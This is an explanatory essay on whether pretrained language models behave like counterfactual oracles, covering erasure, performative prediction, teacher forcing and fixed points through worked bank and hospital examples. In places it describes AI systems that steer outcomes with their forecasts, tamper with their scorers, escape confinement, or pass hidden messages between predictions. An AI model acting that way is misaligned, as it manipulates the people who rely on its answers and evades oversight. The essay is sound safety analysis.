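# Are pretrained language models counterfactual predictors?

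## Oracles, erasure and how language models are pretrained

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. It can affect the world only through what people do after reading its answers. Researchers became interested in oracles because they look safer than systems that act by themselves, and because many of the things people want from a very capable system, such as a diagnosis or a price forecast, are answers anyway.

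A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text that already exists. This stage, called pretraining, puts the model in a position close to that of a counterfactual oracle, a system designed to predict what would happen if nobody read its prediction. How close a given model comes to being such a predictor depends on what its developers trained it on, what they did to it afterwards and how people use it.

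### How an answer can make itself true

The counterfactual oracle is a remedy for a problem older than AI, which is that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an invented bank, solvent and well run, in the America of 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He also noted that a prophecy can change behaviour so much that it fails. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022) describes the prizewinning analysis of how a rumour of collapse can bring down a real bank.

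Suppose that instead of a rumour there is an oracle that people trust. They ask it whether the bank will fail this week, and it earns one point if its answer turns out right. In this invented example, the bank has a 3% chance of failing if nobody hears an answer. If the oracle announces that the bank will survive, little changes, and the answer is right 97% of the time. If it announces that the bank will fail, depositors run, and the answer is right 99% of the time. The forecast of failure has the higher expected score, but it ruins a sound bank. A training process that rewards accuracy, and lets people act on the answer before it checks the outcome, favours this harmful forecast even if the oracle isn't malicious.

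*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses much the same case, a respected system whose bankruptcy forecast frightens off investors. In its diagrams, a causal path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. As long as that path is open, a system that maximises its reward has both the incentive and the means to influence the world.

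### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, look for a design that stays safe under pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the highest possible reward by escaping its confinement, and at least one of the answers open to it would bring the escape about. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer removes the motive to manipulate readers, but it also leaves the oracle with no motive to be right. Their solution is to score the answer only in the cases where nobody reads it:

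1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time. They settle beforehand from which source a machine will read off the result.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o. Nobody sees it yet.
3. A random draw decides whether anybody ever will. With some small probability the draw hides the answer, an event that Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, E.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle accordingly. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it said.

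The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S must be a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. A simple example is S = 2Fo − o², which is the more familiar −(F − o)² plus F². Its expectation, 2·E(F)·o − o², peaks at o = E(F). Because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, rather than E(F).

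Suppose that, in the bank example, erasure happens 5% of the time. A forecast of failure now earns a point only when the forecast is erased and the bank fails anyway, so its expected reward is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. A forecast of survival has an expected reward of 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485, so the destructive answer no longer has an advantage. People read the oracle's answer in the other 95% of cases, but the oracle has no information about whether its answer will be erased when it produces it.

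All this rests on one condition, which Armstrong and O'Rourke write as E(F | E, o) = E(F | E): given an erasure, the expected outcome is the same whatever the oracle answered. The condition has a direct counterpart for a system that predicts the next item in a sequence, which is the form that matters for language models. Given the history so far and an erasure, the next observation must have the same probability whatever the prediction was:

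P(next observation | history, erasure, prediction p) = P(next observation | history, erasure, prediction p′), for any two predictions p and p′.

This requirement applies to the oracle's surroundings rather than its inner workings, and careless operators can break it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because people would read the second answer and act on it, and the first oracle's best answer would then be a forecast of a world in which they do. The oracle must also be unable to interfere with the automatic scorer. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that restates the design in machine learning terms, Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so a capable enough oracle might tamper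 with it. He was told in reply that a simple distance computed on a stored answer leaves much less room for tampering than most training set-ups do. That seems right, though some risk remains.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment in which they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When the public saw the prediction, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. A company that would make 6 with the prediction hidden thus makes 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased cases but not on public ones, because it kept predicting the profit the company would have made with the prediction hidden. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been correct for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.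 Such a prediction, accurate once people have reacted to it, is called a fixed point, and the training did not reward the network for finding it. A counterfactual oracle's public predictions are therefore wrong, predictably and by design, whenever publishing them changes the outcome.

### How pretraining works

The forum post on online supervised learning identifies the requirement in this design that carries over most easily, which is that the labels be independent. Labels are the correct answers used in training, and they are independent if the system being trained has no causal influence on them. Hiding the oracle's answer is one way to get independent labels, but language models get them in another way.

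Pretraining starts from a corpus, a fixed collection of text such as web pages, books and computer code. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the token that really came next, x_t, and computes the log loss:

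loss at position t = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A model that gave the real token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The training program averages this loss over a batch of text, computes how a small change in each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) would alter the average, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this until it has gone through the corpus. With its sign reversed, the log loss is also a proper scoring rule, because the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows such a context. The log loss therefore serves the same purpose in pretraining as S does for the oracle.

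During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real preceding text and never from its own earlier guesses, a procedure known as teacher forcing. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The bank closed its doors on Thursday", and after "The bank" the model puts most of its probability on "opened". It incurs a loss for that, but at the next position it still receives the real words, "The bank closed", and has to predict "its". The wrong guess does not change the text that follows.

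A comment on the forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) gives a toy example of why this matters. A system predicts one value and then a second. When the first value is 0, the second is always 0 too, so it is easy to predict. Otherwise, the second value varies in a complicated way. If the system's guess at the first value could determine the second, the system would benefit from guessing 0 too often. In training it gains nothing by this, because both values come from the data and the system predicts the second from the true first value, not from its own guess.

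Teacher forcing does not stop a model from looking ahead. As the post explains, a model has to work out where a chess game is heading in order to predict the next move. The usual architecture also lets training shape the computation at one token to help predict much later tokens, sometimes making the prediction of the very next token worse. Looking ahead improves predictions of a text that already exists, which is different from steering the text towards something easier to predict. The post calls mixing up the two one of the most common confusions about these models.

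Pretraining produces a base model. Most developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a narrower task such as answering users helpfully, and freeze the weights at release. From then on, the model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again, so it now works from its own output. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that a system with frozen weights receives no reward and continues to follow the policy it learned in training.

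Erasure and pretraining meet at this point: in both, the answer cannot affect the thing that scores it. The oracle's score comes from an outcome that unfolds while its answer sits in a sealed store. The language model's score comes from a text whose author finished it before the model made any prediction. If the corpus contains a newspaper report of a bank that failed in 1932, the model may give the word "failed" a high probability or a low one, and no depositor will move a dollar on account of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition holds here without any random draw, since the next token in the corpus is the same whatever the model outputs. The oracle gets its independence from secrecy, and the language model gets it from the order of events in time. (An erased case also differs from an old document in what it teaches about answers that people will read, a difference that belongs to the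 second check below.)

### No reward for influence, and no regard for it

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls a system consequence-blind if it chooses its prediction without regard to the effects of making that prediction. Both kinds of training seem to aim at this property. The post likens consequence-blindness to the goal of a counterfactual oracle, and it argues that pretraining on human text is consequence-blind because nothing the model does has any causal effect on the text. A consequence-blind predictor has no reason to make self-fulfilling forecasts, or to gather power or resist being switched off to improve its predictions.

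A consequence-blind system can still reason about consequences, such as those of a central bank's decision. It leaves out only the consequences of its own output. Such a system is not necessarily harmless. When it predicts the words of an ambitious and deceitful person, its output is ambitious and deceitful, although the ambition belongs to the character.

The word also covers two claims that are easy to confuse: that training gives no reward for influence, and that the trained model ignores its influence. The first is about how the developers set up training, and someone with access to the data and the training code could settle it by inspecting them. The second is about how the trained model behaves, including in situations that never came up in training.

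Two models can have the same loss on the corpus without being the same kind of predictor. One might always output the text that would have followed if nobody had read its output. The other might do the same unless it detects that people will read its forecast and act on it, in which case it outputs whichever forecast will come true. The two make identical predictions during pretraining because no output affects the corpus. They differ only after release, when, for example, somebody asks about a bank and publishes the answer. Pretraining neither rewards nor penalises the second model for this difference.

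Writers disagree about how much the absence of reward tells us about the trained model. Everitt and colleagues expect the deployed system to go on acting as if its answers had no effect, whether or not they have one, because the labels in supervised learning do not depend on the answers. This is a natural default, but it assumes that the description "maximises the reward it had in training" fits the system both before and after deployment. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* holds instead that an oracle blind to every kind of impact its predictions have would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make it likely through training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* itself warns that a training goal of this kind does not guarantee a model that shares it.

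*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to infer a model's properties from how it was trained. They require consequence-invariant training, in which the system learns from a fixed dataset and is never selected for the effects its predictions have when people use them. They consider the objection that a capable predictor might learn to influence the world anyway, and do not claim that the absence of reward is enough to answer it. They derive an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two factors: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any single level of loss before training has favoured any of them, and how far training can raise that share by accident. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect the second factor to be small, but Bengio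 and colleagues give only plausibility arguments that both are small, not a proof. Unlike an ordinary language model, their system learns from statements that record who claimed what, because they expect a model that imitates raw human text to pick up human drives.

So the step from "training gives no reward for influence" to "the model ignores its influence" needs support of its own, and for a particular model each claim can fail for its own reasons. Six checks cover the places where this can happen:

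1. Can the model's output change the text against which training scores it? If it can, this is performative prediction, in which a model shifts the very distribution that it predicts, and training may reward influence after all.
2. What does the model predict when people will read its answer? Here the trained model is at issue and not its training.
3. How much of the corpus did language models shape? Text that earlier models wrote or influenced weakens the assumption that the data owe nothing to systems like the one in training.
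4. Does text about AI systems make the model predict itself? A model that treats its own output as the work of an AI system is no longer just continuing a human document.
5. What did fine-tuning reward? Many methods score text that the model has just produced, often by its effect on a reader.
6. Do deployed outputs come back to the model? They can return within a single conversation, through a search tool or in the corpus of a successor.

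## First check: can the model's output change the text it is scored against?

Someone can do this check without looking inside the model, because it concerns how training works. They need to know which text the developers scored the model on, and whether the model's output could have led anyone to write that text differently. In an ordinary pretraining run it could not have, because the corpus was complete before the run began. Comparing the loss in such a run with the loss of a model that does affect its data shows which reward is missing from pretraining. The case where developers release a model, collect new data and train again falls in between.

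### Two losses and their gradients

Write θ for the model's weights and ℓ(z; θ) for its log loss on a text z. The corpus is a sample from some distribution D, which gives each possible text z a probability D(z). Pretraining lowers the expected loss under D:

L_pre(θ) = Σ_z D(z) · ℓ(z; θ)

The weights appear in only one place here, inside ℓ. The gradient, which records how fast the loss changes with each weight, is therefore

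∇L_pre(θ) = Σ_z D(z) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Now suppose that people read the model's output and react to it, and that the developers score the model on what happens next. The distribution of the data then depends on the weights, so D becomes D_θ, and the expected loss becomes what the literature calls the performative loss:

L_perf(θ) = Σ_z D_θ(z) · ℓ(z; θ)

The weights now appear twice, and the product rule gives two terms:

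∇L_perf(θ) = Σ_z D_θ(z) · ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ_z ℓ(z; θ) · ∇D_θ(z)

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) derive this split for continuous data in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. We can call the left-hand sum the fitting term and the right-hand sum the influence term. The fitting term adjusts the predictions to match the data as they are, and the influence term adjusts the data. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the influence term pushes towards weights that make badly predicted texts rarer and well predicted texts more common, regardless of whether those texts are true or good for anybody.

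In pretraining, D does not depend on θ, so ∇D(z) is zero for every text. The influence term is therefore exactly zero at every step of the run, however capable the model is. The training program estimates the gradient from a random batch of text, so the estimate is noisy, but it is still an estimate of the fitting term alone. In this notation, Armstrong and O'Rorke's condition on an erased answer is that D_θ is the same for all θ.

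An ordinary pretraining run changes the model's weights many times without affecting the data. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues explain in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that updating a model's parameters leaves the data distribution as it is, and only deploying the updated model shifts it. During an ordinary pretraining run, the developer doesn't deploy the model between updates, and the remaining batches come from text that already exists.

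### A bank whose depositors read the forecast

A new version of the invented bank shows both terms at work. The bank fails with probability 0.05 if nobody reads a forecast. If people read a forecast p, some of them withdraw their money, and the probability of failure becomes

q(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p

For simplicity, we assume the forecaster's only adjustable parameter is p. Its log loss is −ln p when the bank fails and −ln(1 − p) when the bank survives.

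Suppose the developers train the model on records of many such banks from the years before anyone published forecasts. Failures make up 5% of these records whatever probability p the model predicts. The derivative of the expected loss is (p − 0.05) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below 0.05 and positive above it, so training settles on p = 0.05. This is the counterfactual prediction, which erasures would also have produced. At that value, the expected loss on the old records is 0.199 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

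Publishing the forecast raises the probability of failure to 0.09 and the expected loss to 0.316. The forecast of 0.05 matched the old records, but it is too low once it is published. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this result for outcomes that respond linearly to a prediction. The added loss grows with the square of the distance between the predictions in use when the data were collected and those in use later, multiplied by the square of the strength of the reaction. In the bank example, the old records correspond to a forecast of zero, the new forecast is 0.05 and the strength is 0.8, so the failure rate rises by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. They treat classical supervised learning as the special case in which the strength is zero.

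Now let the developers score the forecaster on what happens after people have read the forecast, and let the training program take the reaction into account. The expected loss is

L(p) = −q(p) · ln p − (1 − q(p)) · ln(1 − p)

and its derivative again has two parts:

L′(p) = (p − q(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + 0.8 · ln((1 − p) / p)

The fraction is the fitting term and the logarithm is the influence term. At p = 0.05, the fitting term is −0.84, which by itself would raise the forecast towards the observed failure rate of 0.09. The influence term is +2.36, which outweighs it, so training lowers the forecast. A lower forecast frightens fewer depositors, so more banks survive, and a forecaster with a low p incurs almost no loss when a bank survives. The two terms cancel at p ≈ 0.014, where the expected loss is 0.274 and the bank fails 6.1% of the time, more than four times the forecast rate.

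The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest probabilities, but only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that classical proper scoring rules can fail to elicit correct forecasts when forecasts influence outcomes. They fail even when the forecaster conditions on variables that separate the forecast from the outcome.

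The table lists the main cases. The rows on retraining and the fixed point belong to a procedure explained in the next part.

| How the forecast arises | Forecast p | Failure rate once people read it | Expected loss once people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on records from before the forecasts | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.316 |
| First retraining | 0.09 | 0.122 | 0.377 |
| Second retraining | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.421 |
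| Fixed point | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| Lowest loss with the reaction included | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.274 |

In this example, the forecaster that exploits its influence does less damage than the others because its calm forecast keeps more banks open, but this result depends on the numbers chosen. In the earlier version of the bank, the forecast of failure had the higher score because announcing failure made it almost certain. Here even the most alarming forecast brings the probability of failure only to 0.85, while a calm one leaves it near 0.05, so a calm forecast makes the outcome more predictable. The loss also has a shallower minimum at an alarming forecast, near p = 0.93, where the bank fails 79% of the time and the expected loss is 0.605. A training program that followed the full gradient in small steps from a starting forecast above about 0.59 would end up there.

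Hudson (2025) gives the general reason in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Strictly proper scoring rules, under which only the honest answer gets the best expected score, give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. If a prediction can change the outcome, they therefore reward moving it towards an extreme. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the closest a forecast can get to the true risk without triggering extra care, so 90% of these patients are expected to die. Its expected log loss is about 0.44, compared with about 1.03 for a forecast just above 70%, because most of the patients then live. A developer who wanted only accuracy and looked only at the score would prefer the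 forecast that leads to more deaths.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Hudson credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the term "performative prediction" in 2020. Their framework separates two possible meanings of "good predictor" in this setting.

A model with weights θ_S is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor of the data that arise when people use that same model:

θ_S = argmin_θ Σ_z D_{θ_S}(z) · ℓ(z; θ)

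A model with weights θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model itself would bring about:

θ_O = argmin_θ Σ_z D_θ(z) · ℓ(z; θ)

The definitions differ in the subscript of D, because stability scores every alternative on the same data, while optimality scores each alternative on the data it would produce. In the bank example, the stable forecast is 0.25, since 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the optimal forecast is about 0.014. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, for forecasts of a yes-or-no event under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. An optimal prediction need not be a fixed point, and in the bank example it is far from one.

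When a model's data go out of date, developers usually retrain it. They gather data while some version of the model is in use, then search for the weights that would have predicted those data best. The search compares all the candidate weights on the same records, without accounting for how the data would have differed if another candidate had been in use. Each round of training therefore contains only the fitting term.

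In the bank example, the first release forecasts 0.05. The developers collect records, find that 9% of the banks failed and release a forecast of 0.09. In the next set of records 12.2% of the banks failed, and in the one after that 14.8%. After ten rounds of retraining the forecast is about 0.229, and it keeps rising towards 0.25. A theorem in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers this case, where the best new prediction is a constant plus a multiple of the old one. Here each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.8, and the fixed point is 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25.

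In this example, retraining raises the loss after release from 0.316 to 0.377 and then to 0.421, even though each new forecast fits the latest records better than the old one did. The loss rises because failure rates nearer to one half are harder to predict. A system that used its influence to lower the loss would go down to 0.014 instead of climbing to 0.25. The climb is good evidence that ordinary retraining does not exploit a model's influence, even when that influence is large.

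Whether a fixed point is anything to worry about is a separate matter. The forecast of 0.25 is honest, and people who read it learn the true risk. It also describes a world in which banks fail five times as often as they would if nobody had published anything. Treutlein and Hudson nevertheless prefer a predictor that ends up at a fixed point to one that optimises its effect on the world. It reports what it believes, and nothing in its training picks out the fixed point that suits the score. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and on how the search proceeds. If depositors ignored small risks and panicked at large ones, there could be a calm fixed point and a disastrous one, and the first forecast released might decide between them. Treutlein and Hudson regard predictions about things that the system cannot influence as safer than either kind, and they say so in the same post. This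 seems right to me as a ranking, 

though the depositors of a bank at its disastrous fixed point would take little comfort from it.

Repeated retraining may never converge. In Hudson's hospital example, a forecast of a 90% death rate brings extra care, which lowers the rate to 20%. A forecast of 20% leads the hospital to withdraw that care, and the rate returns to 90%. The example has no fixed point, so complete retraining alternates between the two forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson show that repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge if changing the forecast always changes the outcome by a smaller amount, as in the bank example, where the factor is 0.8.

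Hardt also shows that, when the reaction has this simple form, successive retrained forecasts contain enough information to remove its effect. The bank's first three forecasts are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.122. The ratio of the second increase to the first, 0.032 / 0.04, gives the strength of the reaction, 0.8. Subtracting the reaction's effect from the second forecast, 0.09 − 0.8 × 0.05, gives 0.05, the rate at which banks fail when nobody reads a forecast. So developers could in principle recover a counterfactual prediction without hiding any forecasts. But Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the reaction's strength once the reaction or the underlying rate drifts, and people's reactions to a language model surely do drift.

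Training a new language model on recent web text is a loose version of this retraining, because people wrote some of that text after reading the output of earlier models. The new model's own output still cannot affect its corpus, so the influence term in its training remains zero. But the developer can no longer assume that the data describe a world without such models. How unsafe that assumption is depends on how the corpus mixes old and model-influenced text, which the third check covers.

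### What it would take to reward influence

The ordinary gradient leaves out the influence term, so a developer would not add it to a training run by accident. Computing the term requires knowing how the data respond to the model, and the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes computing the full gradient without that knowledge as infeasible. Methods that estimate the term try different models and observe how the data change. For example, the algorithm in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) slightly raises and lowers each parameter and estimates how the data distribution shifts.

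Izzo and colleagues instead compare the data from successive releases. In its general form, their method needs at least as many earlier releases as the model has parameters to distinguish a reaction from noise. That is practical for a bank's credit model with a few parameters, but a language model with billions of parameters would need billions of releases, and a stored corpus doesn't contain the results of any of them.

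Simpler procedures can reach the same reward without anyone knowing how the data respond. Treutlein and Hudson list several. One is to keep a running average of the score that each forecast earned after its release and then choose the forecast with the best average. For the bank, the average loss would be 0.562 for a forecast of 0.25, 0.316 for 0.05 and 0.274 for 0.014, so the procedure would choose 0.014 without containing any model of depositors. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning techniques, have the same effect because they make a system more likely to repeat whatever scored well, even if it did so by changing the world rather than describing it. Developers use reinforcement learning on most language models after pretraining, and the fifth check deals with what that training rewards.

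Selection among whole models can also favor influential predictors. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search that scores each setting of a learning algorithm by the loss it accumulates over a long episode. Even if the weight updates within each episode contained only the fitting term, the search would still favor settings that produced influential predictors. Hudson adds the examples of economic competition between developers and population-based training, in which many models train side by side and the more successful ones replace the others.

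For a pretrained language model, this means asking how its developers chose it from their trial runs. If they compared the candidates on held-out text that already existed, the choice rewarded only prediction. If they released several candidates and kept the one whose predictions came true most often, or whose users returned most often, the choice depended on the consequences of the output. Such a choice exerts far less pressure than the gradient, because it picks from a few candidates and cannot build an influential model step by step. It would matter more if developers repeated it over many generations of models.

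In Hudson's remaining routes, a model has learned to search for high-scoring predictions, generalises from historical data to a setting it can influence, or is trained without gradients. The first two concern what a model does after release, so inspecting the corpus cannot rule them out.

### Easy tokens and hard ones

The same problem could also arise on a smaller scale, within a single text. Each token becomes part of the context for the tokens after it, so a model might lower its total loss by choosing an early token that makes later ones easier to predict. We would expect pretraining to encourage this if the model wrote its training text one token at a time.

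The toy example under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* has a fuller form that shows why it does not. The model starts from some text x and predicts two values, z₁ and then z₂. It has three parts. The part f turns x into an internal representation, g₁ predicts z₁ from that representation, and g₂ predicts z₂ from the representation together with z₁. The training loss is

ℓ(z₁, g₁(f(x))) + ℓ(z₂, g₂(f(x), z₁))

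The z₁ that goes into g₂ is the true value from the data, so g₁ appears only in the left-hand loss. The gradient for g₁'s weights therefore has no term involving z₂.

Suppose that z₁ is 0 in half of the texts and 1 in the other half. After a 0, z₂ is always 0. After a 1, z₂ is one of eight values, all equally likely given x. A model that gives the true probabilities has an expected loss of 0.693 on z₁ and 1.040 on z₂, or 1.733 in total. Now suppose the model raises its probability that z₁ is 0 to 90%, because texts that begin with 0 are easy to continue. Its loss on z₁ rises to 1.204. Its loss on z₂ is still 1.040, since half of the texts still begin with a 1. The total rises to 2.244, so training pushes the probability back to 50%.

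The result is different if the model writes the text and the developers score it on how well it predicts its own writing. The model that favours 0 then has a total expected loss of 0.533, against 1.733 for the model with even odds, and a model that always wrote 0 would have no loss. This is the influence term again, on the scale of a sentence. Favouring the easy token helps only when the model's choice of token becomes the text, which never happens in pretraining.

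The same comment considers a subtler strategy, in which an early prediction carries a hidden message to a later one. Let x be a whole number, z₁ the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it.) Suppose g₁ is large enough to calculate these numbers and g₂ is not. For x = 10, g₁ could predict 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the last decimal places. If g₂ received this prediction, it could add 55 and 34 to get 89. In training, however, g₂ receives the true value, 55, so it never sees the 34. The extra decimals only make the prediction of z₁ slightly wrong, so training removes them.

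### Why planning ahead is not steering

As the previous section noted, training also shapes the computation at early tokens to help predict later ones. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, this happens through attention, which lets the computation at each token use intermediate results from earlier tokens. When training lowers the loss on a late token, the gradient flows back through these connections. This raises the question of whether later losses shape earlier predictions in the same way.

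*How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites evidence that this preparation occurs. Research on how models recall facts found that models retrieve information about a noun as soon as it appears. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is very likely to be "is", and the tower's location doesn't help predict it. The model retrieves the location anyway, because it may help predict later tokens.

The post also describes informal experiments with eight models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Four were ordinary transformers. In the other four, the experimenters blocked the gradient from flowing back through attention, so training could not adjust early computation to benefit later tokens. The blocked models predicted almost as well as the ordinary ones at the smallest size but fell further behind as size increased. The post gives no figures and warns against treating these results as strong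 evidence, but they fit the view that larger models gain more from preparing for later tokens.

In the toy model, f is this shared computation. Both losses depend on f, so training adjusts it to help predict both z₁ and z₂. If f has limited capacity, training may sacrifice some accuracy on one value to gain more on the other. For example, if x contained clues about which of the eight values follows a 1, f might use most of its capacity on those clues and give g₁ less useful input for predicting z₁. The model would then predict the next token less accurately in order to predict a later one better. But texts that begin with 0 would be no more common, and predicting 0 too often would still reduce neither loss.

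An early position might help with a later token through its internal representation or through the token the model outputs there. Pretraining allows only the first, which is the one planning uses, because it always supplies the real token in place of the model's output.

The argument depends on teacher forcing more heavily for f than for g₁. The commenter points out that if the developers fed g₁'s own prediction into g₂ during training and let the gradient flow through it, f would benefit from leading g₁ to make predictions that were useful for z₂, even if they predicted z₁ less well. Checking a particular model therefore means finding out whether any part of what its developers call pretraining used text that the model had just generated. A later comment on the same post makes this point about o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning. Each token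 o1 produces becomes part of its input and can help or hurt the final result, so the token's consequences affect the model's training.

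## Second check: what does the model predict when its answer will be read?

Suppose a model fully passes the first check. It is a base model with frozen weights and no fine-tuning, and no language model shaped any of its corpus. A newspaper asks it how likely the invented bank is to fail and prints the answer on the front page. The answer now affects whether the bank fails. During training, the model's answers never affected the events they described, and the training data do not determine what it will output when they do.

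### What old text cannot teach

Pretraining neither rewards nor penalises a model for allowing for the effects of its own predictions. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* why there is no penalty. A penalty would require a case in which the prediction would be expected to change the outcome but, for some unusual reason, did not. A model that allowed for its influence would get that case wrong, and training would correct it. Pretraining text contains no such cases because it was written before the model made its predictions.

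Rubi and Johannes make the same argument in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. The underspecification of the title is that many different policies reach the lowest possible loss on the training data, so the loss cannot decide between them. (They are Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, so the agreement between the two texts is weaker evidence than it looks.)

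The bank example from the previous section shows how large the gap can be. There, publishing a forecast p raises the probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.8p. Suppose one model always forecasts 0.05, while another forecasts 0.05 for banks in old documents but gives the fixed point, 0.25, when people will read its forecast. Both models have the same loss on the old records, so more training on those records would not distinguish between them.

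Erasure would correct this forecast. The developers now ask about live banks, and the model detects that people will probably read its answer and forecasts 0.25. A random draw then hides 5% of the answers, and only the hidden answers count towards the score. The banks in those questions fail 5% of the time, since no depositor saw the forecast, and a forecast of 0.25 has an expected loss of 0.343 on them. Training therefore lowers the forecast to 0.05. This works because the draw comes after the answer and selects from questions that people actually ask, so nothing in a question reveals whether it will count. An old newspaper article, by contrast, differs from a live question in its date, wording and much else, so a model can learn a separate rule for each.

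Rubi and Johannes write that the erased predictions would ordinarily have influenced the world, so training with erasure may produce a different model than training on historical data would. They add that this training is slow and expensive and wastes most of the chances to learn. It is also fragile, because people who want an answer may ask again, perhaps in other words, which breaks Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition. If the newspaper prints the second answer, training on the supposedly erased first one pulls the forecast up towards the fixed point.

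The argument from underspecification holds only if the model can distinguish a live question from an old document. If it could not, it would have to treat both alike, and training on the corpus would keep its forecast at 0.05. But a capable model can probably tell them apart from a date alone.

### Four kinds of forecast for one bank

A newspaper can get a forecast from a base model in two ways. It can write the opening of a news report dated next Friday, stop after "The bank has", and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "failed" and "survived". Or it can write the opening of an expert's column and let the model fill in the expert's number. Either way, the figure the newspaper prints depends on which situation the model has learned to predict.

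It may predict the world in which nobody reads the answer. The forecast is then 0.05, the same as a counterfactual oracle's.

The model may predict the world in which people read its answer. Its forecast must then account for the reaction it provokes, and the only figure that remains accurate after publication is 0.25. Hubinger and colleagues note that finding fixed points is computationally hard in general, and that a model might approximate one by following the chain of reactions to a certain depth. For the bank, this gives the same rising figures as repeated retraining, but within a single calculation and without releasing anything. A model that chose its forecast to minimize expected loss, rather than to be accurate, would print 0.014.

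The model might also predict a world in which people consult a stand-in predictor, without connecting that predictor with its own output. If the stand-in always forecasts 10%, the model's forecast is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.13. Rubi and Johannes consider this relatively safe because the calculation ends with the stand-in and there is no fixed point to look for, but they leave open which stand-in a model would use. If it used an accurate copy of itself, the copy's forecast would depend on a further copy, and the regress would lead back to 0.25. They think this figure may be less dangerous because nothing would have selected it for its effects.

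Finally, the model may be continuing the prompt with whatever such documents usually contain, rather than forecasting. If financial columnists in the corpus habitually put the risk of any respectable bank at 2%, the model writes 2%, whatever the bank's actual risk.

| What the model predicts | Forecast | Failure rate once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| The world in which nobody reads the answer | 0.05 | 0.09 |
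| The world in which people read it, reported accurately | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same world, with the forecast chosen for the lowest loss | 0.014 | 0.061 |
| The world in which people read a stand-in's forecast of 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.154 |
| A column like those in the corpus | 0.02 | 0.066 |

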